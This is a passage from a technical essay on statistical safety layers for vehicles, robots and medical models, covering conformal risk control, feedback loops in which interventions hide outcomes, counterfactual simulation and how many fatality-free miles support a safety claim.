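The designers have to cap λ itself, here at 1, because refusing to brake later than 16.7 m doesn't solve the problem if λ keeps rising in the background. The proof still works, because the cap can only make λ lower than the sum of its updates. The cap also extends the 6.5% bound from the first 1,000 approaches to any 1,000 consecutive approaches, since λ can never start a period more than 1 above the safe value.

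Even with the cap, the bound guarantees nothing about any single action. It allows up to 65 full losses in 1,000 approaches, and all of them could happen at school crossings.

The problem is worse if a full loss is a death. Engineers might set ε to one in a million, but the 15 in the bound doesn't depend on ε, so the guarantee would still permit 15 deaths at the start. Starting at λ_safe reduces this to 5, which is still too many. The rule also can't find the right setting without losses. Every step without a loss makes the system less cautious, until losses return or λ reaches its cap. This is reasonable for outcomes that people can tolerate at a known rate, such as close stops or failed grasps on a factory conveyor, but not for fatal crashes.

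### Graded losses

One response is to score near misses, so that λ falls before a serious accident happens. In the example, a stop with a near-miss score of 0.3 lowers λ by 0.025, so the vehicle then brakes 25 cm earlier.

Grading matters because the rule comes from a method with only two possible losses. Conformal prediction turns a model's output into a set of values that should contain the true one with a chosen frequency, such as 95%. It assumes that past and future data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, which isn't true for a machine whose brakes wear out. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, drops this assumption. It widens the set each time the true value falls outside it and narrows the set slightly otherwise. This is the rule's update with a loss of 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and the miss rate converges to the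 target.

A prediction set always has a safe setting, which is to include every possible value, but a vehicle may have no equivalent. But applying the rule directly to decisions avoids reacting to harmless errors. If the brakes are stronger than predicted, adaptive conformal inference counts a miss and widens the interval even though the vehicle stopped with room to spare, whereas a loss based on the gap to the obstacle would be zero.

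Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, call the standard method's main weakness "severity-blindness": it responds the same way to a near miss and a catastrophe. They replace the loss for a miss with 1 + βc, where c is the cost of any resulting safety violation, scaled from 0 to 1, and β sets the weight given to that cost. With a 5% target, a step size of 0.1 and β = 4, the adjustment after a harmless miss still takes 19 steps without a miss to reverse. A miss with the worst possible violation counts as a loss of 5, and its adjustment takes 99 such steps to reverse.

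This update limits both the miss rate and the average cost. In the long run, the miss rate plus four times the average cost is at most 5%. The miss rate alone is therefore at most 5%, and since each miss has a cost of at most 1, the average cost is at most 1%. The argument assumes that violations happen only when a prediction misses, so the controller must always be able to find a command that meets its safety constraint. That may be impossible just after a severe violation, when the error margin is widest.

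However, grading can't rule out a death, because any positive target allows the worst outcome over enough decisions. If a death scores 1 and a near miss scores 0.001, a target of 0.001 permits a near miss at every decision, but also one death per thousand decisions.

### A verified backup

The other reply is to prevent crashes with a verified backup controller and use λ only for other losses. In the braking example, the cap at λ = 1 keeps the extra distance from going below zero, so the envelope's proof still applies. The update then determines only how often the vehicle stops uncomfortably close. The backup controller can also provide the safe setting that the proof needs.

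Lekeufack and colleagues describe a general way to combine the two. The system picks the most useful action whose predicted loss is at most λ, and reverts to a safe decision once λ falls to λ_safe. The update compensates for a biased risk model. If the model predicts half the true loss for every action, λ settles lower and the average true loss still meets the target. But the update doesn't make the model better at telling dangerous actions from harmless ones. If the predictions are mostly noise, λ may fall until the system does little except revert to its safe decision, so useful behaviour isn't guaranteed.

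If the disturbance bound is false, an adjusted margin may or may not help. On the oily road where braking at 16.7 m ended in a collision at about 4 m/s, a vehicle with λ = 0.6 would start braking 4 m earlier and stop 0.7 m short. But that margin would have come from earlier close stops. A vehicle that had made only clean approaches would still crash. The backup controller can also limit the information available to the update, because each time it intervenes, the system can't observe what would have happened otherwise.

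### Late and missing losses

The basic rule assumes that the system learns the loss from each decision before making the next one. In practice, a mechanic may discover only weeks later that a hard stop damaged the brakes.

The simplest solution is to apply each loss when it arrives. Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, give a bound for this in the case of prediction sets. If a loss can arrive up to d decisions late, the average after T decisions differs from the target by at most

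B/(ηT) + (d + 1)/T,

where B is the range over which the threshold can matter. With B = 1 and the step size and target from the braking example, the bound after 1,000 decisions is 6.1% without delay and 11.1% with a delay of 50. The effect fades with time, because the delay adds a fixed number of losses to the total. But all of those losses can come in a single run, before the system has had any chance to react.

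Following every pending outcome may also take too many resources. Wang and Simeone's method randomly chooses which outcomes to follow and for how long, then gives more weight to the losses it observes. For instance, if it had a one-in-four chance of observing a loss, that loss counts four times. On average, this makes up for the losses it doesn't observe.

The more outcomes the system can follow at once, the faster the average approaches the target. If it can follow c outcomes, the gap shrinks in proportion to (d/T)^(c/(c+1)). For a delay of d = 50 and T = 1,000,000 decisions, this expression is about 0.7% when c is one and 0.04% when c is four, compared with 0.005% when the system can follow every outcome. A capacity on the order of ln(T/d), here about ten, is enough to match the unlimited rate.

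The weighting depends on the choice being random. If a fleet operator investigates only the incidents that passengers report, the probability of observing each loss is unknown, and the operator can't calculate the weights. Wang and Simeone tested their method on tasks such as tumour segmentation and question answering, where a prediction doesn't affect the next case.

### Margins that hold over several steps

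Many controllers plan a short distance ahead, so their error margin has to hold for the whole plan. This is harder if the model of the machine also changes during operation. *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) addresses both problems for a drone whose neural network keeps adapting to the wind.

The method uses how far the drone's motion has drifted from the prediction, because the drone can't measure the force its model has missed without measuring acceleration directly, which it can't do. The method looks back over a window as long as one plan and finds the largest drift that built up over any part of it.

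This score is available only after the period the plan covers has passed. Ten-step plans therefore need ten separate thresholds, used in rotation. The first applies to the plans made at steps 1, 11, 21 and so on. By the time a threshold is used again, the outcome of its previous plan is available, so the usual conformal update works for each threshold separately. If each threshold meets the target in the long run, so does the average across all plans.

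The controller still has to convert accumulated drift into a limit on the disturbance at any moment. Cherenson and Panagou assume that the disturbance changes by at most a known amount per second. A large disturbance therefore can't appear and vanish instantly, so it must cause a certain amount of drift. If its rate of change is at most R and the drift is at most q, the disturbance is at most √(2Rq), provided that the drift is small relative to the length of the plan. With R = 2 m/s² per second and q = 0.04 m/s, the limit is 0.4 m/s². A sudden gust could break this assumption, just as a sudden change in gradient could break Feng and colleagues' assumption about the train track.

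In Cherenson and Panagou's simulated drone flight between obstacles, their limit held for 98.77% of plans, against a target of 90%. With an alternative method for estimating the disturbance, the limit held for only 50%, and the drone hit an obstacle. When they switched off the network's adaptation, the limit held for 94% of plans, but the margin was too wide for the drone to fit through a gap. Adaptation reduced the errors, and the conformal update set the margin to match the remaining error.

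The flight lasted only five seconds, so each of the ten thresholds had at most ten updates, which is too few to test a long-run guarantee. The 90% target is also loose, because at 20 plans a second it allows an average of two per second to have too small a margin. Most of those plans needn't end in a crash, but the theorem doesn't limit how many do. It also assumes that the controller can always find a safe command for the current margin.

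### Policies that change their own data

A vehicle that learns from its data to brake later will then collect more data on late braking. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) describes this two-way dependence between data and behavior, known as feedback covariate shift. This dependence makes standard statistical estimates unreliable, because they treat the data as if earlier results had not influenced its collection.

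The basic update rule can handle this because its bound holds for any sequence of losses. But when a new policy, which assigns a probability to each action in each situation, is too risky, the update rule adjusts only after the losses have occurred. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) estimate the risk before deployment, using data from an older policy known to be safe.

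Suppose the safe policy brakes early on 90% of approaches and late on 10%. Early braking leads to a close stop 1% of the time and late braking 8% of the time, so the safe policy's overall rate of close stops is 1.7%. A new policy, which gets passengers to their destination faster, brakes late on 80% of approaches. The new policy's rate of close stops is unknown, but each policy's probability of braking early or late is known. The new policy is eight times as likely as the safe policy to brake late.

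Conformal Policy Control limits this ratio to a cap β. To apply the cap, the system draws an action from the new policy and sometimes rejects it and draws again. With β = 2, the system always accepts early braking but accepts late braking only a quarter of the time, so the two end up equally common.

| Cap β | Share of late braking | Rate of close stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 (the safe policy) | 10% | 1.7% |
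| 1 | 33% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 50% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 60% | 5.2% |
| 8 (the new policy) | 80% | 6.6% |

The system can estimate the last column from the safe policy's records alone. With a cap of β = 2, late braking is five times as common as under the safe policy, so each record of late braking counts five times. The calculation also treats the next outcome as the worst possible one. With 1,000 records, this adds about half a percentage point to the estimate, so a cap of 2 only just meets a 5% limit, and the same cap would fail with 100 records.

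Prinster and colleagues start the search at the most cautious cap, loosen it gradually, and stop at the first cap that fails. Choosing the least cautious policy that appears safe would favour policies whose risk happened to look lower in the data than it is.

If losses lie between 0 and 1 and the limit is 5%, the theorem bounds the expected loss by 5% plus 0.95 times an instability term. This term measures how much the chosen cap would change if one record were replaced by another. If the term is 0.01, the bound is 5.95%. Unlike the long-run bounds, this one applies from the first deployment.

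The method still has limits for a safety layer. The safe policy must sometimes take the bolder action, or there are no records to reweight, so a backup controller that always brakes fully would be useless as a reference. The situations must also keep coming from the same distribution, which is doubtful when one action determines the next situation. Prinster and colleagues note that the guarantee is an average over situations, so it is less informative about whether an action is safe in a particular case.

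In one of their experiments, a language model proposed sequences in a test problem modelled on the design of biological molecules. Without the cap, the share of infeasible proposals eventually exceeded 80%. Moderate caps slightly improved the final results because the model wasted fewer attempts. But the caps that helped set the risk limit above 60%, which is far too high for a vehicle.

Guo and colleagues identify two further problems. First, the theorem covers only the exact weights, which require a sum over every order in which the data could have arrived. Even 20 records have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, so the practical method uses approximations. Second, losses can differ widely between deployments even when the expected loss is 5%. For example, nine calibration datasets out of ten might lead to a policy with a 2% loss and the tenth to one with a 32% loss.

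Their own method approximates the weights more systematically and aims to keep the risk below the limit with high probability. It estimates the largest amount by which any candidate policy's risk might be underestimated, then adds this margin to every policy's estimated risk. If the margin is 1.5 percentage points and the limit is 5%, only policies with an estimated risk of 3.5% or less qualify. If none does, the system can deploy a known safe policy instead. The guarantee holds only asymptotically, as the number of rounds grows, so it provides little assurance about the first few updates, when the system has the least data.

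### Why good learning doesn't bound dangerous misses

*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a probabilistic model that continually estimates the risk of a deployed AI system and restricts the system when the estimate is too high. The paper notes that this model can improve steadily and still miss the cases that matter most.

One of their theorems concerns regret, the difference between the total loss of the learned policy and that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. Under assumptions that many neural networks don't satisfy, the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. But the best fixed policy may itself be dangerous, and a low average can include individual steps with large losses. Banerjee and Raju state that the result doesn't guarantee safety at each step. They add that engineers have to establish separately whether interventions reduce risk, because neither low regret nor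 good prediction shows this.

Another theorem divides the probability that the true risk exceeds its limit into two parts. In the first, the estimated risk is also too high, so the system can respond. In the second, the estimate looks acceptable, so the system misses the danger. If the first part has a probability of at most 1% and the second at most 2%, the true risk exceeds its limit at most 3% of the time. Better control can reduce the first part to zero, but the 2% bound on the second remains.

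Training on average error may do little about that 2%. Suppose that 10 of a vehicle's 10,000 approaches are on oil, and its risk model is wrong about those 10 and right about the rest. The model is 99.9% accurate but has missed every dangerous approach. Banerjee and Raju's theorem takes the probability of such misses as an input, so engineers have to measure that probability on cases where they know the true risk.

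## Why an intervention hides the outcome it prevented

When a safety layer brakes and no crash follows, either the braking prevented a crash or there was no danger. The outcome is the same in both cases, so a risk model that learns only from outcomes can't distinguish them.

Suppose a vehicle's risk model flags 100 encounters as dangerous. Without braking, 30 of them would end in a crash. The safety layer brakes in all 100, and 1 ends in a crash. Braking prevented a crash in 29 of the other 99 and was unnecessary in 70, but all 99 look the same in the log. Even if engineers assume that braking never causes a crash, they can conclude from this log only that the crash risk without braking is somewhere from 1% to 100%.

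If engineers retrain the model on these outcomes, it learns a risk of 1%. That is the risk with braking, but the safety layer uses it to decide whether to brake. If the layer brakes only when the predicted risk is above 5%, it no longer brakes, and 30 of the next 100 encounters end in a crash.

Further retraining corrects the error only for a while. With all 200 encounters in the data, the estimate is 15.5%, so the vehicle brakes again. Six more rounds of successful braking bring the estimate down to 4.6%, and the vehicle again stops braking. As this cycle repeats, the crash rate settles near the threshold of 5 per 100, although constant braking would have kept it at 1 per 100.

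### Selective labels

A closely related problem arises in courts and banks. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) describes data in which earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, no one learns whether that defendant would have returned to court after being released on bail. The released defendants aren't a random sample, so a model that predicts their behaviour well may be wrong about the ones in jail. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, notes that the data for evaluating a new decision system come from the system it is meant to improve.

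A safety layer's log is more misleading than a court's. An analyst can see that the outcome of releasing a jailed defendant is missing, but when the safety layer brakes, the log records "no crash", which is the outcome of braking and not of continuing without it. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) distinguishes these two sources of bias as selective labels, where a decision leaves the outcome unobserved, and intervention effects, where the decision changes it.

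Discarding the braked encounters and training only on the rest does not solve the problem, because the remaining data would come from encounters that the old risk model considered harmless. Their crash rate might be 1 in 10,000, but that rate would not apply to the flagged encounters. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes the equivalent for lending, which is to train only on accepted applicants, as a naive solution.

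### Medical models that defeat their own predictions

Hospitals have the same problem when a model's warnings lead to treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts whether patients with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond to a warning with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure stays at a safe level. In a standard evaluation, the model then appears to have overestimated the risk.

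*Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (Lenert et al., 2019) points out that the more effective a model and its interventions are, the faster the model will appear to degrade. In the braking example, a correct prediction of 30 crashes looks badly wrong when the brakes prevent all but 1. If worse brakes prevented only 5 of the 30, the same prediction would look nearly right.

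*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2023) estimated the size of the effect using 130,000 intensive care admissions from Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The researchers simulated doctors acting on a model's predictions, and varied how often doctors followed the predictions and how well the treatment worked. They then trained or retrained models on the altered records.

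Each mortality model flagged patients above a risk threshold set to catch 90% of deaths. After a single retraining, the models lost 9% to 39% of their specificity, the share of survivors they correctly left unflagged. In the retraining data, patients saved by treatment counted as survivors even though they had looked like patients who die. This made the retrained models worse at separating the two groups, so they had to raise more false alarms to keep catching 90% of deaths.

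Using one model also made another less accurate. A new mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity if the hospital was already using a model for acute kidney injury, because preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths. When both models ran at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. A new crash model for vehicles could have the same problem if engineers trained it on logs from a fleet that already had automatic braking.

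Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every setting, and concluded that hospitals may have to record when a model was in use. Their results depend on assumptions about treatment and adherence, which hospitals rarely know in advance, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

Acting on a prediction can also cause the predicted outcome. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that estimates a 9% chance of survival for certain transplant patients with severe lung failure. The hospital reserves a form of life support for patients with at least a 10% chance, so these patients don't receive it and die. After retraining, the model's estimate for such patients falls to 0%. Something similar could happen if a vehicle's hard braking caused rear-end collisions and its risk model counted every crash as evidence of danger ahead. The vehicle would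 then brake even more often.

### Evidence from robots and vehicles

As of late 2026, there seems to be no published experiment in which a robot's or vehicle's safety layer retrained on its own interventions and researchers counted the failures that followed, though several studies cover parts of the problem.

The gap between the two risks is easy to measure when researchers can repeat the same fault with and without an intervention. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) did this with a robot arm that had to stay inside a box-shaped workspace. The arm left the box in 83 of 180 faulty runs without a protective stop and in 19 of 180 with one. A model trained only on the runs with the stop would estimate an 11% risk that such a fault takes the arm out of the box, but the risk without the stop is 46%.

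The closest test on driving data is *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026). A driving world model generates video of what would happen if the vehicle followed a given path. Developers train such models mostly on recorded drives, in which the driver nearly always avoided any potential collision. The study gave two existing models, Vista and GEM, the scene half a second before each of 100 real crashes. Vista generated a collision for 9 of these scenes and GEM for 12. In the other videos, the vehicle often slowed down despite instructions to continue, and sometimes the other road user faded from view.

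A new model trained on crash videos as well as routine driving generated a collision in 86 of the 100 scenes. It also generated false collisions in 8% of routine clips from the same video collection, compared with 2% for the two older models. The crash data may not explain all of the improvement, because the new model's training also put extra weight on other road users, and its crash videos came from the same collection as the test scenes.

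A small test with a research van suggests the bias affects decisions. In six trials, a human drove the van toward a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart. The researchers later used each model to choose between braking and continuing at 30 recorded moments after the dummy started to cross. The new model led to braking every time, and Vista only 30% of the time. At 30 moments before the crossing, the new model led to unnecessary braking three times and Vista never did. However, the bias came from human drivers, and the test did not involve a safety layer that retrained itself.

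Interventions can also deprive the performance controller of experience. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trained agents to play a two-player version of the game Snake, some with a shield that blocked risky moves. When tested without the shield, an agent trained without it won 870 of 1,000 games, and one trained with it won 698. Penalising the second agent for each blocked move raised its wins to 776 at best. With the shield on, each agent won between 906 and 925 games.

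In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), however, agents kept some of the benefit after the researchers removed the shield, especially if they did so gradually. Rewards were rare in those tasks, and the shield had helped the agents find them. Gradual removal still didn't prevent all safety violations.

### Recording the action with the outcome

The simplest remedy is to log each action the machine takes with its outcome, and estimate the risk of each action separately. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends the same for learning behind a shield: the part of the algorithm that evaluates actions should learn from the executed action as well as the blocked proposal. In the 100 encounters, the model would then estimate a 1% risk with braking and would have no data on the risk without braking. This prevents the false conclusion that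 braking is unnecessary, but the 30% risk without braking remains unknown. Recording what the overridden controller would have done, as in the Neural Simplex design, identifies the action that was prevented but not the outcome it would have had.

To estimate the risk of not braking, engineers need some flagged encounters in which the vehicle didn't brake. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact estimates from selective data under two conditions. There must be some chance of observing the outcome in every kind of case, and the recorded data must include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome.

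Human and automatic decisions tend to violate different conditions. Suppose a remote supervisor can cancel the braking, and does so in 20 of the 100 encounters after recognising a plastic bag on the camera. None of the 20 ends in a crash, so the estimated risk of not braking is 0%. But without braking, all 30 crashes would have occurred among the other 80 encounters, where the risk is 37.5%. The estimate is wrong because the log doesn't include what the supervisor saw. Engineers can log every input to an automatic rule, so its decisions don't depend on hidden information. But if the rule brakes in every flagged encounter, the log has no examples of what happens without braking.

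Standard statistical corrections don't solve this because they need examples of both actions, as does the reweighting for feedback covariate shift. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues more generally that such corrections often fail on selective labels, even when no hidden factors influenced the decisions.

Differences between decision-makers can supply some of the missing outcomes. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that a case with no observed outcome under one decision-maker might have had one under another. Lakkaraju and colleagues use the same fact in a method called contraction. They start with the defendants a lenient judge released, whose outcomes are known, and remove those the model rates as riskiest until the release rate matches a stricter judge's. They can then compare the model's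 failure rate with the stricter judge's.

A fleet with two software versions allows a similar comparison. If one version brakes above an estimated risk of 5% and the other above 10%, the second version's log records what happens without braking when the estimated risk is between 5% and 10%. The comparison requires both versions to drive in similar traffic, which they may not do if the operator tries new software on quiet roads first. Neither log contains unbraked encounters above 10%, where the information matters most.

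### Counterfactual simulation

A simulator can run the same encounter twice, once with braking and once without. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) uses simulation to score an emergency braking system against a "causal oracle" that establishes whether braking could have avoided each collision. In simulated crossing traffic, the system braked in 26,276 of 34,663 avoidable collisions, or 76%. It also braked in 799 of 71,497 encounters that needed no braking, or 1.1%. Neither percentage can be calculated from a road log, because the log doesn't show which collisions were avoidable or which encounters needed no braking.

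*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) applies counterfactual replay to robot arms that follow spoken-style instructions. The method saves the full state of the simulator and the controller every few steps, restores it, and lets the robot either continue or run a scripted recovery. The study ran 128,340 such branches from 1,562 original episodes. Of 66 failures by one controller, only 14 had a saved point from which the robot had an estimated chance of at least 50% of succeeding if it simply continued. With the scripted recovery, 33 failures had such a point. In some other conditions, the recovery script made success less likely.

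They also calculated when an alarm is worth acting on. In their main test of that controller, about 14% of episodes failed, always by running out of time. Stopping a failure at the start would save time worth 0.23 of a reset, while stopping an episode that would have succeeded would lose the equivalent of up to 1.3 resets. Successes were over six times as common as failures, so even a monitor that caught every failure would break even only if it raised false alarms in no more than about 3% of successful episodes. One of their actual monitors had a false-alarm rate of 7.25% and a break-even rate of 1.01%, so it did more harm than good.

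Including the harm from crashes changes this calculation. If each of the 100 braking interventions causes one unit of harm through delay and discomfort, braking is worthwhile as long as a crash causes more than 100/29 ≈ 3.4 units. But engineers need a counterfactual method to learn that the interventions prevented 29 crashes.

The replay has to reproduce the original encounter. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues checked 3,000 replays, and all matched the recorded joint movements exactly. But a stricter test showed that some replays had given the controller different sensor noise, so they corrected the software and reran those branches. *BranchDrive* (2026), a dataset of simulated drives repeated with different actions, had no repeated runs of the original drives to measure simulator noise, so it cautions against treating differences between its branches as exact causal effects.

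An exact replay can still be unrealistic if the simulated people don't behave like real ones. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) duplicated a simulated scene and made the leading car brake in the copy to see whether the follower would hit it. The simulator's default driver model keeps very large gaps, so there were no collisions, and the researchers had to add more aggressive drivers to get useful results. Similarly, if simulated pedestrians always jumped out of the way, the 100 encounters would produce no crashes even without braking, and the simulation would reinforce the error it was meant to correct. A world model trained only on drives that ended safely would have the same problem.

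### Near misses as substitute outcomes

Near-crashes are far more common than crashes. In *Simulating the Unseen*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) cite a large American study of everyday driving that recorded only hundreds of crashes but thousands of near-crashes. They argue that models should learn from near-crashes because estimates from crashes alone are too noisy.

Estimating crash risk from near misses is harder. A common measure is time to collision, the time until impact if nobody changes speed or direction. Li and colleagues note that there's no agreement on what values between about 1 and 2.5 seconds imply, because so many of these events end safely. They consider such measures reliable for ranking events by severity but not for estimating absolute risk.

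Braking prevents near misses as well as crashes, so a vehicle that brakes at 17 m and stops with several metres to spare records neither. Engineers could instead use the time to collision at the moment the safety layer intervenes, before braking has changed it. At 10 m/s and 17 m this is 1.7 seconds, in the middle of the ambiguous range. Because the braking rule triggers at a fixed distance, the time is the same for every stationary obstacle approached at that speed, so engineers can't use it to separate the 30 dangerous encounters from the 70 harmless ones.

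### Deliberate non-intervention

The most direct way to learn what happens without braking is to withhold braking in a random sample of flagged encounters. Random selection ensures that the sample is comparable to the other flagged encounters. Banks can learn in the same way by granting some loans they would normally refuse, although some of those loans will not be repaid.

To estimate the 30% crash risk without braking to within about 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, engineers would need roughly 81 encounters in which the vehicle did not brake. About 24 of those would end in a crash, compared with about one if the vehicle had braked. Paiva and Tewari (2022), in *Methodology for Testing and Evaluation of Safety Analytics Approaches*, reject such experiments in industrial workplaces because it "seems irresponsible" to expose workers to higher risks. They add that serious incidents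 are so rare that a trial would take far too long.

Randomisation is easier to defend when nobody knows whether an intervention helps. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend trials that randomly assign whole hospitals or wards to use a prediction model or not, although they acknowledge such trials can be expensive, slow or unethical. Engineers can also withhold braking on a closed track with a foam obstacle, where a collision injures nobody. This test shows how the vehicle behaves, but not whether a real pedestrian would have stepped back.

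On the road, a vehicle could randomise between options within the safety envelope. For example, it could start braking at 17 m on some approaches and at 20 m on others. The results would show how much the extra distance reduces close stops. They wouldn't show the risk of not braking at all, but an operator that never intends to remove the braking rule may not need that estimate.

### Learning the machine's dynamics

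Another approach is to learn how the machine moves instead of learning from crashes. In the braking example, a stop that took 14 m instead of 10 showed that the brakes were weaker than modelled, although nothing went wrong. This prediction error can be measured whichever controller is in charge, so an intervention also provides evidence. Methods that learn the disturbance bound, such as Fisac and colleagues', therefore don't need to know what would have happened without the intervention.

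The measurement also helps establish what would have happened without the intervention. If the brakes need 14 m to stop the vehicle from 10 m/s, the safety layer was needed if the performance controller would have waited until 13 m were left, but not if it would have braked with 15 m left.

However, this works only for a stationary obstacle. The risk in the 100 encounters also depends on whether pedestrians stop and other drivers give way, and they may react to the braking. A model of the whole scene includes these people, unlike a model of the vehicle's brakes, but it has to learn from recorded drives. Vista and GEM show how such a model can miss collisions when nearly all of those drives ended safely.

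The vehicle also measures its dynamics only in the states it enters. A safety layer that always brakes early and gently collects no data on emergency stops at the limit of the tyres' grip, so the model has to extrapolate to the situations where it matters most. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), which builds safety layers on learned dynamics, warns that unfamiliar sensor inputs or a wrong dynamics model can cause the safety layer to make a dangerous situation worse. Its safety layer monitors the uncertainty of its own predictions, and if no available action keeps that uncertainty below a threshold, the robot should halt and request human help. A robot arm playing Jenga, one of the test tasks, can do this, but a vehicle at 10 m/s needs several metres to halt and has to rely on its brakes.

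## How much a record of safe operation proves

A system can learn how its brakes behave without crashing, but someone still has to decide whether the updated system is safe enough to operate. The most direct evidence is a record of operation without serious harm. A few million miles can be enough to assess common outcomes such as minor collisions. Deaths are so rare that even hundreds of millions of miles without one prove fairly little, and a system that keeps changing may not stay the same long enough to drive that far.

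### The mileage calculation

Suppose that every mile carries the same small probability r of a fatal crash, independently of all other miles. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn). Setting this chance to 5% and solving for n gives

n = ln 20/r ≈ 3/r.

A system must drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its true rate is below one fatal crash per 100 million miles. This means that a system with a higher rate would have had at most a 5% chance of producing the same record. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below that threshold.

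Kalra and Paddock did this calculation for the RAND Corporation in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Using the 2013 death rate on American roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles, they got 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. This is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. The other rows below allow for failures.

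| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

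The mileage in the second row is much larger because a count of x events varies by about √x through chance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles to observe. The mileage in the third row gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If the system were only 5% better than human drivers, the test would need 215 billion miles.

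Waymo's cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that they had 55 fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95%. That implies about 3 such crashes instead of 58, a difference far too large to be chance. But even if there had been no deaths, the total would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. Their calculation also assumes one system with a constant fatality rate, whereas Waymo's miles come from several cities and successive software versions.

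### Updating a belief after every mile

The Bayesian approach does produce a probability that the rate is low, but it needs a prior, which gives each possible rate a weight for how plausible it is before any driving. Each safe mile multiplies the weight of each rate r by 1 − r, and the weights are then rescaled to add up to 1. A single mile barely changes the weights. Before rescaling, 100 million safe miles reduce the weight of a rate of one per 100 million to 37% of its original value, and the weight of a rate 100 times lower to 99%.

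With a uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, it again takes 275 million miles to reach 95% confidence that the car's death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. The Jeffreys prior, also a standard choice, puts more weight on very low rates, so it takes only about 176 million. Neither prior uses anything engineers know about the car. The choice of prior would hardly matter if the data included many failures, but a record without failures corrects a bad prior slowly. If a safety layer relaxed its limits once its own confidence estimate reached 95%, it would do so about 99 million miles earlier with the Jeffreys prior than with the uniform prior.

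### Taking the worst prior

In Conservative Bayesian Inference (CBI), the assessor states only a few beliefs that they can defend, rather than a complete prior. The method then finds the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the least confidence in the safety claim.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) to driverless cars. Their assessor has confidence θ that the car meets an engineering goal ε, here a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. The assessor also believes the rate can't be below one death per 10¹⁵ miles, because even perfect software can't prevent every burst tyre.

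If no deaths occur, the worst prior has only two possible rates. Cars that meet the goal only just meet it, which makes a clean record as unlikely for them as the belief allows. The rest have a rate just above the claimed limit p, which makes a clean record as likely for them as possible. The confidence after n clean miles is then

θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)).

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident before testing that a vehicle meets its engineering goal. After 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure, the assessor can be 95% confident that the vehicle's death rate is no higher than the human rate. If the initial confidence is only 10%, this takes 476 million miles. No number of miles without a death can support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, because the assessor has stated no reason to believe the vehicle is safer than that.

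The result therefore depends heavily on whether 90% is a reasonable starting belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this belief could come from a simple safety layer that doesn't use machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional means. Verifying the layer rules out certain failures directly and also reduces the mileage that the whole car needs. If the safety layer learns, the assessor has to justify the 90% again after it changes.

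Under CBI with θ at 90%, a single death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, whereas a uniform prior would then require about 435 million. The increase is so large because the worst prior changes with the data. It now assigns good cars the lowest permitted rate, 1 in 10¹⁵, because such cars would almost never have caused the death. Few engineers would believe that a car designed for 1 in 10¹⁰ is really that good, so the result is pessimistic partly because the assessor has stated so little. An assessor who can defend a more realistic lower limit would need fewer miles.

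Zhao and colleagues also warn against reusing a worst-case prior for a different question. The prior that gives the least confidence that the death rate is below a limit differs from the one that gives the highest expected death rate, so using the first to calculate a worst-case expected rate gives an answer that is too optimistic.

### When a clean record lowers confidence

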